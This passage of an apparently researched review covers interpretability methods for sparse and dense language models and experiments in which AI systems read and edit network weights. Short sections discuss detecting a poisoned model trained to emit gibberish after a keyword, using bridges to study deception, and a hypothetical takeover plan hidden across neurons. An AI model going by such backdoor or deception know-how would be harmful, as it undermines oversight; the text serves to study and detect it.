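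The greater uncertainty is whether the ratio of 100 to 1,000 holds at this scale, which nobody has tested. If the number of layers and the number of connections per neuron stay fixed, the total parameter count grows with the square of the number of nonzero weights (L0). Suppose that matching GPT-3 takes 1.75 billion nonzero weights, 1% of GPT-3's parameter count. That is 118 times the highest L0 on the frontier plot, so the total parameter count would grow from 1.9 billion to about 27 trillion. Training on the same amount of text as GPT-3 would then take about 150 times as much compute. If matching GPT-3 took 17.5 billion nonzero weights instead, training would take about 15,000 times GPT-3's compute, far above the estimated range.

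Memory would be a problem even in the first case. The weights, gradients and running averages of a model with 27 trillion parameters would take up about 425 terabytes, enough to fill more than 5,000 80-gigabyte H100s.

Researchers could first measure how the compute ratio changes across existing model sizes. Mack and colleagues' ratio fell from about 14 to 8 as their model grew, but they tested only two sizes. Other researchers could train small dense models to the same losses as Gao and colleagues' released sparse models and compare the compute used.

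## Can dense models be given small circuits?

Weight-sparse training takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense training, and it produces a new model instead of explaining one that people already use. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to get small circuits out of dense models. Some train a sparse model to match a dense one block by block, some retrain the dense model so that fewer of its parts interact, and some replace its weight matrices with sparser ones.

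### Bridges

In their preprint, Gao and colleagues train a weight-sparse model alongside an already trained dense model. Before each attention and MLP block, a bridge translates between the two residual streams. Its encoder converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and its decoder does the reverse. Both use a linear map, and the encoder also applies AbsTopK, which keeps only the values furthest from zero.

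A bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose dictionary is the sparse model's residual stream. The sparse model's weights connect dictionary entries at one layer to entries at the next, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder doesn't show how one leads to the other.

Training adds three losses to the usual next-token loss. Let dᵢ and sᵢ be the dense and sparse residual streams before block i, and let fᵢ and gᵢ be the encoder and decoder there. The first loss trains the bridges to translate accurately:

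matching loss = Σᵢ [ NMSE(fᵢ(dᵢ), sᵢ) + NMSE(gᵢ(sᵢ), dᵢ) ]

NMSE is the mean squared error, normalised so that streams of different sizes count equally.

A translation can have a small squared error and still lose something the next block needs. The other two losses therefore run hybrid models, which start as one model and finish as the other. Let y be the dense model's predictions, Sᵢ the sparse model from block i to the end, and Dᵢ the same part of the dense model:

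dense-to-sparse loss = Σᵢ KL( y, Sᵢ(fᵢ(dᵢ)) )

sparse-to-dense loss = Σᵢ KL( y, Dᵢ(gᵢ(sᵢ)) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions. For i = 3, the dense-to-sparse term runs the first three blocks of the dense model, encodes the result, and passes it through the remaining blocks of the sparse model. Both losses compare the resulting predictions with those of the original dense model.

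Ideally, training would cover every mixture of sparse and dense blocks. A four-layer model has eight blocks, so there are 2⁸ = 256 mixtures. The two losses cover only the 16 that switch models at a single bridge, and Gao and colleagues describe this as a first-order approximation.

### Steering the dense model

Gao and colleagues tested the bridges by changing one channel in the sparse model and carrying the change over to the dense one. They first pruned the sparse model to find a circuit for a task, then picked a node that mattered to the task and had a recognisable meaning. At each token, they computed

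change in the dense stream = α · (a′ − a) · r

where a is the node's activation on the current prompt, a′ is its activation on the paired prompt with the other answer, and r is the row of the decoder for that channel. The steering strength α runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full difference). The researchers also rescale r, because the nodes sit after the normalisation layer and the bridges sit before it.

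Suppose the channel's value is 3 at a double quote and −2 at a single quote, and the first two entries of r are 0.4 and −0.1. Going from the double quote to the single quote at full strength changes the channel by −5, so the first two dense channels change by −2 and 0.5. The decoder can spread the change over all the dense model's channels, so a change in one readable number in the sparse model becomes a change along a direction in the dense model.

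The first experiment used the string-closing task, with a four-layer dense model and a four-layer sparse one. The chosen channel, at the input to the sparse model's last attention block, signals which type of quote opened the string. When the researchers steered this channel towards its single-quote value on a prompt containing a double-quoted string, the dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply.

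In the second experiment, the model had to predict a colon after `while True` and a new line after `return True`. The researchers trained another four-layer sparse model with bridges to the same dense model. They chose a channel at the input to the last MLP block that is strongly negative throughout lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which should end in a colon. Steering it on a `return True` prompt raised the dense model's probability of a colon, but less steeply than in the quote experiment. Gao and colleagues say this is consistent with partly editing the dense model's representation of how the line should end.

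Both experiments show that the bridge can turn a readable channel into a direction that the dense model responds to. They don't show that the dense model computes the quote type with the same neurons and connections as the sparse model, or even in the same order. Researchers can often find a direction that steers a model without first finding a circuit, for example by subtracting the model's average activations on one set of prompts from its average on another. Bridges would be more useful if a whole circuit in the sparse model predicted the dense model's errors, as the bracket-counting circuit did for the model it came from.

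### A bridge for one kind of behaviour

Gao and colleagues consider it too expensive to understand how a frontier model handles everything in its training data. They suggest training a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important set of texts instead, such as ones that involve deception, refusal or goal-seeking. They think this could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, even if researchers can't reverse-engineer the whole behaviour.

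The preprint doesn't test this proposal. A narrow sparse model could be much smaller than one that has to match the dense model on all inputs. However, the training losses only measure agreement on the texts the developers collected. If the dense model refuses requests for one reason on those texts and for another reason elsewhere, training won't push the sparse model to copy the second. Deception is an especially hard case, because developers would need examples of it before they could train the bridge.

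### Sparse attention after training

Another approach is to change the dense model itself. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, retrain finished models so that each attention head moves information between far fewer pairs of tokens, but the weights stay dense.

Softmax attention gives every earlier token some share, however small, so no link is ever fully closed. Draye and colleagues add a gate to each one. For a query q at token i and a key k at token j, the gate is open with probability

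σ(qᵢ · kⱼ)

where σ is the sigmoid function. If the product is 4, the gate is open 98% of the time, and if it is −6, about 0.2% of the time. The head multiplies its usual softmax share by 1 if the gate is open and by 0 if it is closed. A head whose gates are all closed outputs nothing, much as a head with an attention sink can.

Training minimises the expected number of open gates, on the condition that the next-token loss stays below a target τ:

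Σ σ(qᵢ · kⱼ) + λ · (loss − τ)

The multiplier λ falls automatically while the loss is below the target, so training closes more gates. When the loss rises above the target, λ grows, so training improves the predictions. Training also rewards agreement with the original model's predictions, which made it more stable.

Draye and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and to OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion. For OLMo, they froze the original weights and trained only a low-rank adapter, a small set of added matrices.

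| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Attention links still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets, and the sparse OLMo largely kept its scores on a set of standard benchmarks. The GPT-2 model was trained on 64-token texts. If each token can attend to itself and all earlier ones, a head has 2,080 possible links in such a text, so 0.22% is fewer than five links.

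The circuits also became smaller. Explaining a behaviour in the retrained models took up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between heads and MLP blocks. In one task, the model reads a string of letters, then the same string without its last letter, and must predict the missing letter. The heads that matter in the sparse GPT-2 attend a fixed distance back and copy what is there, a pattern researchers already knew from other models.

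These are best cases, and the test behind them is fairly lenient. The researchers ranked components by their effect on a single pair of prompts and kept the smallest set that preserved 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. They froze the remaining components at zero or at their average values, whichever gave smaller circuits for each model. Selecting for small circuits can also favour unfaithful ones, as Drori's replication showed for weight-sparse models.

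The circuits are also much coarser than Gao and colleagues'. Each MLP block counts as one component, although a block in GPT-2 contains about 4.7 million weights. Sparse attention makes it easier to see where information comes from, but no easier to interpret the neurons that process it. Draye and colleagues handle the MLP blocks separately with cross-layer transcoders, and report that fewer heads then contribute to each link between two dictionary entries.

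### Sparse weight decomposition

Yan and colleagues work on the weights directly. They approximate a dense matrix W by the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit, which reads a few of the matrix's inputs and writes to a few of its outputs. For an input h, the matrix's output becomes

hW ≈ z₁b₁ + z₂b₂ + z₃b₃ + …, with zᵢ = h · aᵢ

where aᵢ is the i-th column of A and bᵢ is the i-th row of B. Setting one zᵢ to its average ablates that unit and leaves the others as they were.

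The method chooses A and B to minimise the average squared difference between hW and hAB over a sample of real activations, with a fixed total number of nonzero values. No efficient algorithm is known for solving this exactly, so the method alternates between improving A with B fixed and improving B with A fixed. It keeps only the largest values after each improvement and repeats the cycle up to 40 times.

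Replacing a matrix with sparser factors can take very little text. Yan and colleagues used 16,384 tokens to replace one MLP matrix in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small with factors that had half as many nonzero values as the original, and the model's loss rose by 0.0009. A transcoder needed about 2 million tokens to reach a similar loss. In Qwen3.5-27B, 2,048 tokens were enough to replace one matrix with no measurable rise in loss.

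The researchers then looked for circuits on up to four tasks. In one, indirect object identification, the model reads a sentence in which one person gives something to another. The giver's name appears twice, and the model has to complete the sentence with the recipient's name. The other tasks were completing a date range with a later year, filling in a Python docstring, and choosing a pronoun. On every task they tried, the sparse units needed fewer nonzero weights than transcoders to reach the same level of sufficiency or necessity.

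For the date task, with zero ablation, the sparse units needed 12,303 nonzero weights and the transcoder needed 184,320. This comparison used a sparser setting with a quarter of the original number of nonzero values, which raised the loss by 0.008. Each transcoder entry connects to all 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs of the matrix, for a total of 3,840 connections, so the transcoder's circuit has 48 entries. A sparse unit at this setting has 768 connections on average, so its circuit has perhaps 16 units. Most of the 15-fold difference in weights would then come from fewer connections per unit, and the rest from fewer units.

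An average of 768 connections is also far more than a person can inspect, whereas the whole string-closing circuit in Gao and colleagues' model has 9 edges.

To check that sparsity causes the advantage, Yan and colleagues also split the same matrix into dense factors. These needed more connections than the sparse factors to reach the same performance, even though they reproduced the matrix exactly. When circuit size was counted in units instead of connections, the dense factors were competitive on the name task and at some low targets on the docstring task.

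### Replacing every matrix in GPT-2

Small errors in each matrix add up. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small at a density of about 32%, the loss was 3.90. They then lowered it to 3.44 by adjusting the nonzero values on about 16 million tokens, without adding or moving any connections.

They compared this model with one trained sparse from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights in its blocks (26.8 million). The model trained sparse reached a loss of 3.45 after 2.9 billion tokens, more than 100 times as much text as the decomposition used. The decomposition's total excludes the text that OpenAI used to train GPT-2, so it counts only the text needed to interpret an existing model.

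The circuits found in the sparse-trained model and those from the decomposition were similar in size on the date and pronoun tasks. Removing the sparse-trained model's circuits barely hurt performance on the docstring and name tasks, whereas the decomposition's circuits were necessary on all four tasks.

This comparison is a weak test of sparse training. The sparse-trained model kept GPT-2's original width and had no activation sparsity, and about a third of its weights were nonzero. Gao and colleagues get their smallest circuits from very wide models in which about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The sparse-trained model's training also stopped partway through the sparsification schedule. Yan and colleagues let the search choose only MLP neurons in that model, so it could easily miss a circuit like the known one for the name task in GPT-2, which consists of attention heads.

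The meaning of the decomposed units is less clear. Yan and colleagues looked at six high-ranking units from the date task and had GPT-5.5 describe the 20 passages in which each unit was most active. Four units responded to numbers, quantities or measurements, one to punctuation and one to species names. These descriptions are tentative because the sample was only 2,048 tokens and many of the printed excerpts come from a text about lobsters.

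The decomposition can also produce different units for the same matrix, depending on the starting point or calibration text, and Yan and colleagues don't claim that any one set is the model's true structure. Their sufficiency score compares a circuit with the decomposed model, not with the original dense one. The two models agree closely on average when only one matrix is replaced, but they could differ on particular inputs.

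### Circuit condensation

Senthil Kumar trains a dense model to concentrate one behaviour in a small part of its network. The circuit's units are whole attention heads and MLP blocks, as in Draye and colleagues' circuits. These units have 2,041 possible connections in GPT-2 and 43,993 in Qwen3-4B.

Each round has four steps:

1. Use gradients to rank the remaining connections by how much they matter to the behaviour.
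2. Cut the lowest-ranked 30%. A cut connection carries the activation from a paired prompt with a different answer.
3. Train a low-rank adapter so that the cut model's predictions match the original model's.
4. Accept the cut if task accuracy has fallen by no more than 5 percentage points and perplexity on other text has risen by no more than 5%. Otherwise undo it and try a cut half as large, down to 5%.

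Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. In the third step, the adapter learns from the original model's predictions instead of the correct answers, because training on the answers could teach the model a new way to solve the task.

Senthil Kumar tested four behaviours on eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. The circuits had between 3 and 1,976 connections. In 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour, they were smaller than those the best standard search found in the unmodified model. The average reduction was 8.1-fold, and the largest was 316-fold. The same procedure without the adapter gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32 combinations, so most of the reduction comes from changing the weights.

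Cutting connections gradually also matters. When Senthil Kumar removed all the unwanted connections at once and then trained the adapter for longer, the smallest circuits had a median accuracy of 2.6%, compared with 96.5% for the round-by-round method.

Perplexity on held-out text rose by a median of 9%, which corresponds to an increase in loss of about 0.09 nats. That is roughly twice the increase that Draye and colleagues' method caused in OLMo.

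### Is it still the same mechanism?

A condensed circuit describes a modified model, so it explains the original only if the two work in the same way. Senthil Kumar gives several pieces of evidence that they work similarly. The circuit alone gives the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test prompts. In 10 of the 11 cases where the comparison was possible, it also predicts the original model's errors better than a circuit of the same size taken from the original model. Nearly all the connections it keeps already ranked highly in the original model.

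The name task allows a stricter comparison, because earlier researchers had identified 26 attention heads in GPT-2 that perform it, each with a known role. The standard search found 25 of them, along with 36 other heads. Condensation kept 24 heads, 17 of them from the original 26. It dropped three of the eight backup heads, which mainly take over when the primary ones fail.

A further test suggests that condensation changed the mechanism somewhat. Senthil Kumar swapped the signal that, according to the published explanation, the model uses to identify which name to avoid. The answer flipped as predicted in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit, compared with 64.5% in the unmodified model. The published explanation thus fits the condensed model better than the original model it was written to describe. Condensation may have removed backup paths that normally counteract such a swap, and these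 could matter for understanding how the original model behaves when its internal signals are disturbed.

Condensation also works on only one behaviour at a time. After Senthil Kumar condensed the name task, it became a median of 16 times easier to localise, while the other three behaviours were exactly as hard to localise as before. Explaining a thousand behaviours would therefore require a thousand adapted models. Each behaviour also needs pairs of prompts that have the same form but different one-token answers, which would be hard to write for a behaviour like deception.

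### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition also splits a model's weights into simple units, but it doesn't require each unit to have few connections. It writes a matrix as a sum of components,

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

where each u is a direction that the component reads and each v is a direction that it writes. A second network learns to predict which components matter for a given input. Training rewards using as few as possible, while the model's output has to stay the same when the others are partly or fully ablated. A matrix can thus have thousands of components, as long as each input needs only a few of them.

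The largest complete language model decomposed this way appears to be Bushnaq and colleagues' 67-million-parameter model. Its decomposition failed under long adversarial searches.

Yan and colleagues tried the same method on single matrices in larger models. With the method's original training objective, which compares the model's final predictions, the loss on GPT-2 never came close enough for a fair comparison, even after 1.6 billion tokens. Training the components to reproduce the matrix's own output worked much better, raising the loss on Qwen3.5-27B by only 0.002 after 200 million tokens. The resulting circuits still had more connections than those from sparse weight decomposition.

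This account of parameter decomposition comes from work on a competing method, and measuring circuits by their number of connections favours that method. A component with dense vectors u and v necessarily has thousands of connections, even if the two directions have a simple meaning. Counting connections makes sense if a person has to read each one, as in a weight-sparse model, but parameter decomposition aims for components that a person can describe as a whole.

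### Evidence from a vision model

The simplest way to make a dense model sparse is weight pruning, which developers already use to compress models. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether pruning also gives image classifiers simpler circuits. The main model was DeiT-III, a vision transformer that sorts images into 1,000 classes. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of its weights and retrained the rest. Accuracy stayed within a few points of the original at 70% and fell by about 20 points at 90%.

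The weights did become more modular, splitting more cleanly into groups with few connections between them. Zhang compared each network's modularity with that of copies whose weights had been shuffled, and the gap rose from 0.27 in the dense model to 0.54 at 70% and 1.03 at 90%.

For each of 100 classes, Zhang then looked for the smallest set of nodes that reproduces the model's decisions about that class. The search used a version of Gao and colleagues' learned masks with three changes. Zhang trained circuits to match the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels, kept the normalisation layers from amplifying a signal when other nodes were removed, and compared circuits only after trimming them until they matched their models equally well.

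Under these conditions, the dense model's circuits averaged about 11,000 nodes, or 15% of the model's 74,160. The circuits of the main weight-pruned models were roughly 400 to 600 nodes larger, and they overlapped with one another at least as much as before.

Weight pruning thinned the connections everywhere without reducing the number of parts a decision depends on. The same circuits had about 3 times fewer weights with 70% of the model's weights pruned and 9 times fewer with 90% pruned, but pruning that many weights would shrink any part of the network by nearly the same factors. The circuits also didn't contain a smaller share of the remaining weights than the dense circuits did.

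As a control, Zhang retrained a dense model in the same way but without weight pruning. Its circuits' share of all nodes rose by about 0.2 percentage points, and weight pruning added another 0.6 points. Without this control, the whole increase would have seemed to come from weight pruning.

The ablation method could explain part of the result. Fixing random nodes at their averages harms weight-pruned models more than dense ones, which could make the pruned models' circuits look larger. When Zhang used activations from other images instead, one of the two pruned models tested still had larger circuits than the dense model, and the other showed no clear difference. Weight pruning did not clearly make the circuits smaller in any setting.

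Removing parts of a language model can also change how it works in ways that ordinary measures don't detect. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, deleted 30% of GPT-2's MLP neurons, chosen by the size of their weights, and didn't retrain the model. All 26 heads of the name circuit were still in place, but they favoured the wrong name, and accuracy fell from 94.8% to 17.7%. A model that had lost a random 30% of its attention heads had higher perplexity but got 36.4% right. Deleting the neurons did much more damage than the methods above, all of which keep the loss close to the original, but it shows why average loss is a poor guide to whether a particular circuit has survived.

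### Does this apply to models trained sparse from the start?

Zhang's result is compatible with Gao and colleagues' because the two kinds of model become sparse in different ways. Weight pruning starts from a network that has already spread its concepts over shared neurons. It removes the connections that matter least, then briefly retrains the network to repair the damage, so there is little reason for the concepts to separate. Gao and colleagues' models lose most of their connections during training, while they are still learning which concepts to represent.

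Weight-sparse models can also be several times wider than dense models with the same loss, whereas pruning a dense model's weights doesn't change its number of neurons. Most of the improvement in Gao and colleagues' frontier comes from this extra width. In Zhang's sparsest models, 10% of the weights are still nonzero, about 100 times the fraction in the sparsest language models.

The tasks also differ. Recognising an alligator in a photograph probably takes many more features than closing a string, so a vision model's circuits might be large however it was trained.

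Zhang's criticism of the measurements does apply to Gao and colleagues' result, because their 16-fold difference is a count of edges. Drori's node counts also favoured sparse models on the pronoun tasks, but they came from a search that sometimes found unfaithful circuits. The choice of search made a large difference in Zhang's experiments, where searching without the limit on normalisation made the weight-pruned models' circuits look smaller than they were. Applying Zhang's procedure to the released weight-sparse models and a dense model of equal loss would test the main claim about sparse training more directly than testing another vision model.

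### Comparing the routes

The methods make different things sparse, so their circuit sizes can't be compared directly. Three connections between whole blocks may involve millions of weights, while nine edges in a weight-sparse model involve nine weights.

| Route | Largest model tested | What becomes sparse | Extra training | Main checks on faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | Four-layer dense model | The weights of a second model | A full sparse model and its bridges | Steering the dense model through one channel |
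| Sparse attention | OLMo-7B | Links between tokens | Retraining, with an adapter for the 7B model | Circuit keeps 90% of the preference for the right answer |
| Sparse weight decomposition | All blocks of GPT-2 Small; one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B | Two factors that replace each matrix | None for one matrix; 16 million tokens for GPT-2 Small | Sufficiency and necessity, measured in the decomposed model |
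| Circuit condensation | Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B | Connections between heads and MLP blocks, for one behaviour | Repeated training of an adapter | Removing the circuit; comparing answers, errors and known heads with the original |
| Parameter decomposition | A complete model with 67 million parameters; one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B | The components in use on each input | Learning the components and a network that selects them | Random and adversarial ablation |

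Researchers have applied sparse attention and condensation to complete models with billions of parameters, but both methods leave the inside of the MLP blocks dense. Sparse weight decomposition also decomposes those blocks, but the largest complete model Yan and colleagues have applied it to so far is GPT-2 Small. Sparse attention and sparse weight decomposition could in principle be combined, since the first limits which tokens exchange information and the second limits how each token's information is processed.

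GPT-2 Small would be a natural model for comparing the methods, because Draye and colleagues, Yan and colleagues and Senthil Kumar all used it. A fair comparison would use the same task and ablation for each method and count every weight inside the chosen components. It would also test the circuits' predictions on the unmodified GPT-2 Small, since the circuits are supposed to explain that model.

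## Can AI systems interpret models too large for people to read?

Gao and colleagues expect the circuits behind complex behaviours to be so large that people may need AI systems to interpret them. They think weight sparsity would help those systems too. They suspect that automated interpretability mainly lacks good primitives, or basic units for expressing a model's computations simply. Nodes with few connections or the dictionary entries of sparse autoencoders could serve as such units.

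Gao and colleagues don't test this idea. Most of the relevant evidence comes from dense networks. Researchers made two strong claims about these networks in late 2026. One is that an AI system can read and repair a network by working on its weights, and the other is that most neurons in large language models are already readable.

### Reading a network from its weights

On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT published the blog post *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They printed the weights of small networks as rows of numbers and asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, what each network did. Kundu (2026) reports in *Same Fix, Different Weights* that Astra named the right game for all four game-playing networks, without tools or a list of candidates.

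Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated this experiment three times per network in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each answered correctly 12 times out of 12, and their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights.

The models were therefore using the weights, but probably mostly those in the first layer. The networks take a 10-by-10 grid as input, and the prompt labels which inputs stand for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. If no object ever appears in a cell, the weights from that cell get no gradient and stay near their small starting values. The sizes of the first-layer weights therefore show where objects appear, such as the bottom row for the paddle in Breakout.

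Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three other games. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and whacks it by choosing the "no-op" action. Astra found all nine holes and named the game in all three runs. But it wrongly concluded that the player collects a mole by stepping on it and avoids the no-op action.

Astra also studied three small language models with about 7 million weights each, this time with access to Python. It saw only the middle blocks, yet it named the training language in all six attempts and found exactly the attention heads that copy earlier text. It used a standard interpretability method, multiplying weight matrices together, that the prompt didn't mention. When Kundu ran a similar test on Claude Opus 5.5, all 15 answers included the copying head. They also all gave English as the training language, although one of the three models had learned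 Python code and another romanised Japanese.

Claude could calculate which heads copy text, but it apparently guessed the language. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found the same pattern in image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. One classified photographs from CIFAR-10, a well-known dataset with four classes of vehicle and six of animal. Claude correctly found these two groups in the output weights. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs, which leaves the network's computation unchanged. Claude still found the two groups in their new positions, but it named the classes in CIFAR-10's usual order, so every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong.

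In these sessions, Claude reported reading the first and last layers closely but only sampling the middle ones. Ahmed found no sign that it traced the computation from input to output, which is necessary to explain a circuit. Most of these results come from single runs. Claude also had no tools, so an AI system that can run code might do better.

### Changing 0.016% of a model's weights

The most widely reported MIT experiment involved Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with about 0.8 billion parameters. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, it usually repeated its reasoning until it ran out of tokens. Astra ran the model on practice problems, with a budget of 50 forward passes, and traced the looping to one direction that the MLP blocks in layers 15 and 19 write into the residual stream. It subtracted this direction from 64 columns of output weights in each block. At 1,024 weights per column,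 the edit changed

2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072

weights, or 0.016% of the model. The share of answers that hit the token limit fell from 93.0% to 33.1%.

Kundu repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5 as the editor and got similar gains. GSM8K consists of school-level word problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions:

| Test | Astra: before | Astra: after | Claude: before | Claude: after |
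|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% | 6.7% | 58.1% |
| GSM8K | 13.8% | 67.1% | 11.6% | 68.2% |
| IFEval | 21.0% | 62.3% | 22.2% | 54.2% |

Claude instead left layers 15 and 19 alone and rescaled the final normalisation layer, which narrows the gaps between the scores of possible next tokens. The model then picks less likely tokens more often, which can break a loop. Claude also adjusted the scores of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the model's reasoning. In a control with only the rescaling, MATH-500 rose to about 21 or 22%, roughly a third of the gain, and nearly all of the IFEval gain remained.

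Two edits in different parts of the model fixed much the same fault, so a successful edit doesn't establish what caused the looping, let alone how the model solves a maths problem. Goworek and colleagues point out that the gain comes from stopping the loops, not from better maths, and they cite an analysis in which the gain shrinks sharply under other sampling settings.

Both editors failed on Gemma 3 270M, a smaller model that rarely loops. The Russian news article *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) explains that the model's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause that a small edit could remove. In Kundu's replication, the score changed by −0.8 percentage points (95% interval −1.9 to +0.2).

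An AI system can also find a useful edit by trial and error, as Ahmed notes, or replace the old mechanism instead of explaining it. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites Lehmann's observation that Astra repaired game-playing networks by rebuilding the policy, whereas Claude made small edits. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested AI agents on 42 tasks of this kind. The agents could read small networks, but they couldn't yet patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. Qwen's looping may therefore have been an unusually easy fault to fix.

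Goworek and colleagues tested more directly whether Astra could find a hidden behaviour. They trained two language models with 190 million parameters, one of which learned to write gibberish after a certain keyword. When the poisoned examples were spread throughout training, Astra identified the poisoned model in all 10 runs. When they came at the end, it was right in 7 of 10, which isn't clearly better than guessing, and it mostly concluded that the model had learned to stop writing early. It didn't find the keyword or describe the gibberish in any run.

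A November 2026 report in Hindustan Times notes that the edited models are thousands of times smaller than Astra. It also quotes Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, who thinks Astra probably learned these skills from earlier experiments by people. If so, AI systems might do worse on mechanisms that nobody has described yet.

### Are the neurons in dense models already readable?

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that dense models are much easier to read than most of his field believes. The essay challenges the usual evidence for superposition, an explanation he helped propose.

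One well-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a pointed, V-like shape. According to an October report in Hindustan Times, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one concept and then adds related ones. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, which quotes the essay at length, gives the example of a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron responded to "pr" and also to strings of seemingly random characters in web addresses. When Cammarata decoded the strings, he found that they contained "pr" words.

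The essay's main figures come from two language models:

| Model | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons | 1.7% interpretable |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neurons, random sample of 500 | About 70% have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | About 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are unexplained |

A pole appears to be the positive or negative side of a neuron's range. If so, a neuron with one meaning when positive and an unrelated one when negative would count as two readable poles.

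Reading the change from 1.7% to 90% as a rise in interpretability would be misleading, as thezvi points out. The two figures come from different models, count different units and use different standards. In 2023, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation for each neuron and scored it by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. The new figures count neurons or poles with one main meaning. A neuron that mostly detects "diy" could meet the new standard even if "diy" predicts its weaker activations badly. The two GPT-2 XL figures come from the same model, but their standards and tools also differ.

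Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata is too loose about what counts as a single meaning. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes him as calling Cammarata's essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also doubts that researchers can guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does. In an example from the October report, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks, and correct descriptions of both neurons wouldn't reveal the plan.

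Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit of Qwen3-32B preliminary. Other researchers can't check how he decided that a neuron had one main job until the technical companion paper is published.

### Would readable neurons make circuits readable?

Suppose that Cammarata is right and every neuron in a dense model has a clear label. A researcher would still have to work out how the neurons act on one another. If neuron A writes to the residual channels with weights u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, and a later neuron B reads them with weights w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, the strength of the direct connection from A to B is

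u₁w₁ + u₂w₂ + u₃w₃ + …

if we ignore normalisation. In a dense model this sum is almost never exactly zero. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each, so a neuron in the last layer has direct connections from 47 × 6,400 = 300,800 neurons in earlier layers. In a weight-sparse model, a neuron that reads 10 channels, each written by 10 neurons, has at most 100.

Most of the 300,800 connections are probably weak, and the labels would help a researcher decide which ones make sense. But many weak connections can add up to a large effect, a concern similar to Nanda's about neurons in combination. The relevant neurons may also change from prompt to prompt, as they did in the dense models Li and Subramani tested.

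Cammarata's figures also cover only neurons, but circuits such as string closing depend on attention heads too. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that MLP blocks are already fairly sparse and tractable, but he expects to need different tools for attention and the residual stream.

If most neurons are readable without sparse training, the case for weight sparsity depends less on separating concepts than on reducing connections. But Cammarata thinks larger models learn narrower neurons, and weight-sparse models are still very small. At that size, sparse training does seem to help separate concepts, judging by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's rules for single weights. This advantage could shrink as models grow, while the advantage of having fewer connections remains.

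Cammarata also expects interpretation to become easier as researchers explain more of a network, because each explanation limits what the neighbouring neurons could mean. Weight-sparse models would be good for testing this, since each node has few neighbours and a wrong label should be easier to notice.

### Does an AI reader need fewer connections?

The best evidence that AI systems might be able to interpret models too large for people to read comes from networks that Astra wrote. Given the rules and code of Breakout, Astra chose every weight of a network that plays the game without any training. Only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights are nonzero. Goworek and colleagues then asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to translate an Astra-written Breakout network into Python without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Each model took about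 four to six minutes to do the translation.

This is a complete and checkable account of a sparse network, but sparsity may not be the main reason it was possible. Astra designed the network as a program, with very large weights that switch its decision units fully on or off. Trained weight-sparse models aren't designed this way, and some of their concepts are spread across several nodes. A fairer test would be to train a sparse and a dense Breakout network to the same score and ask an AI system to translate both.

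Sparsity may not reduce how much an AI system has to read. In Kundu's most compact format, a weight takes about 2.6 tokens. A list of nonzero weights must also include their positions, which might bring the total to 10 tokens per weight. If a dense model with 10 million weights had the same loss as a sparse model with 14.8 million nonzero weights, the dense model would take about 26 million tokens to print and the sparse model about 148 million.

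Reading only the relevant part of a model would take fewer tokens than reading all of it. A circuit of 4,000 edges, about the largest average on Gao and colleagues' frontier, would take 40,000 tokens. Even that may be too much to read without tools. The tractor study cites work by Liu and Yang in which Astra read networks with 353 weights reliably but did worse with 3,457.

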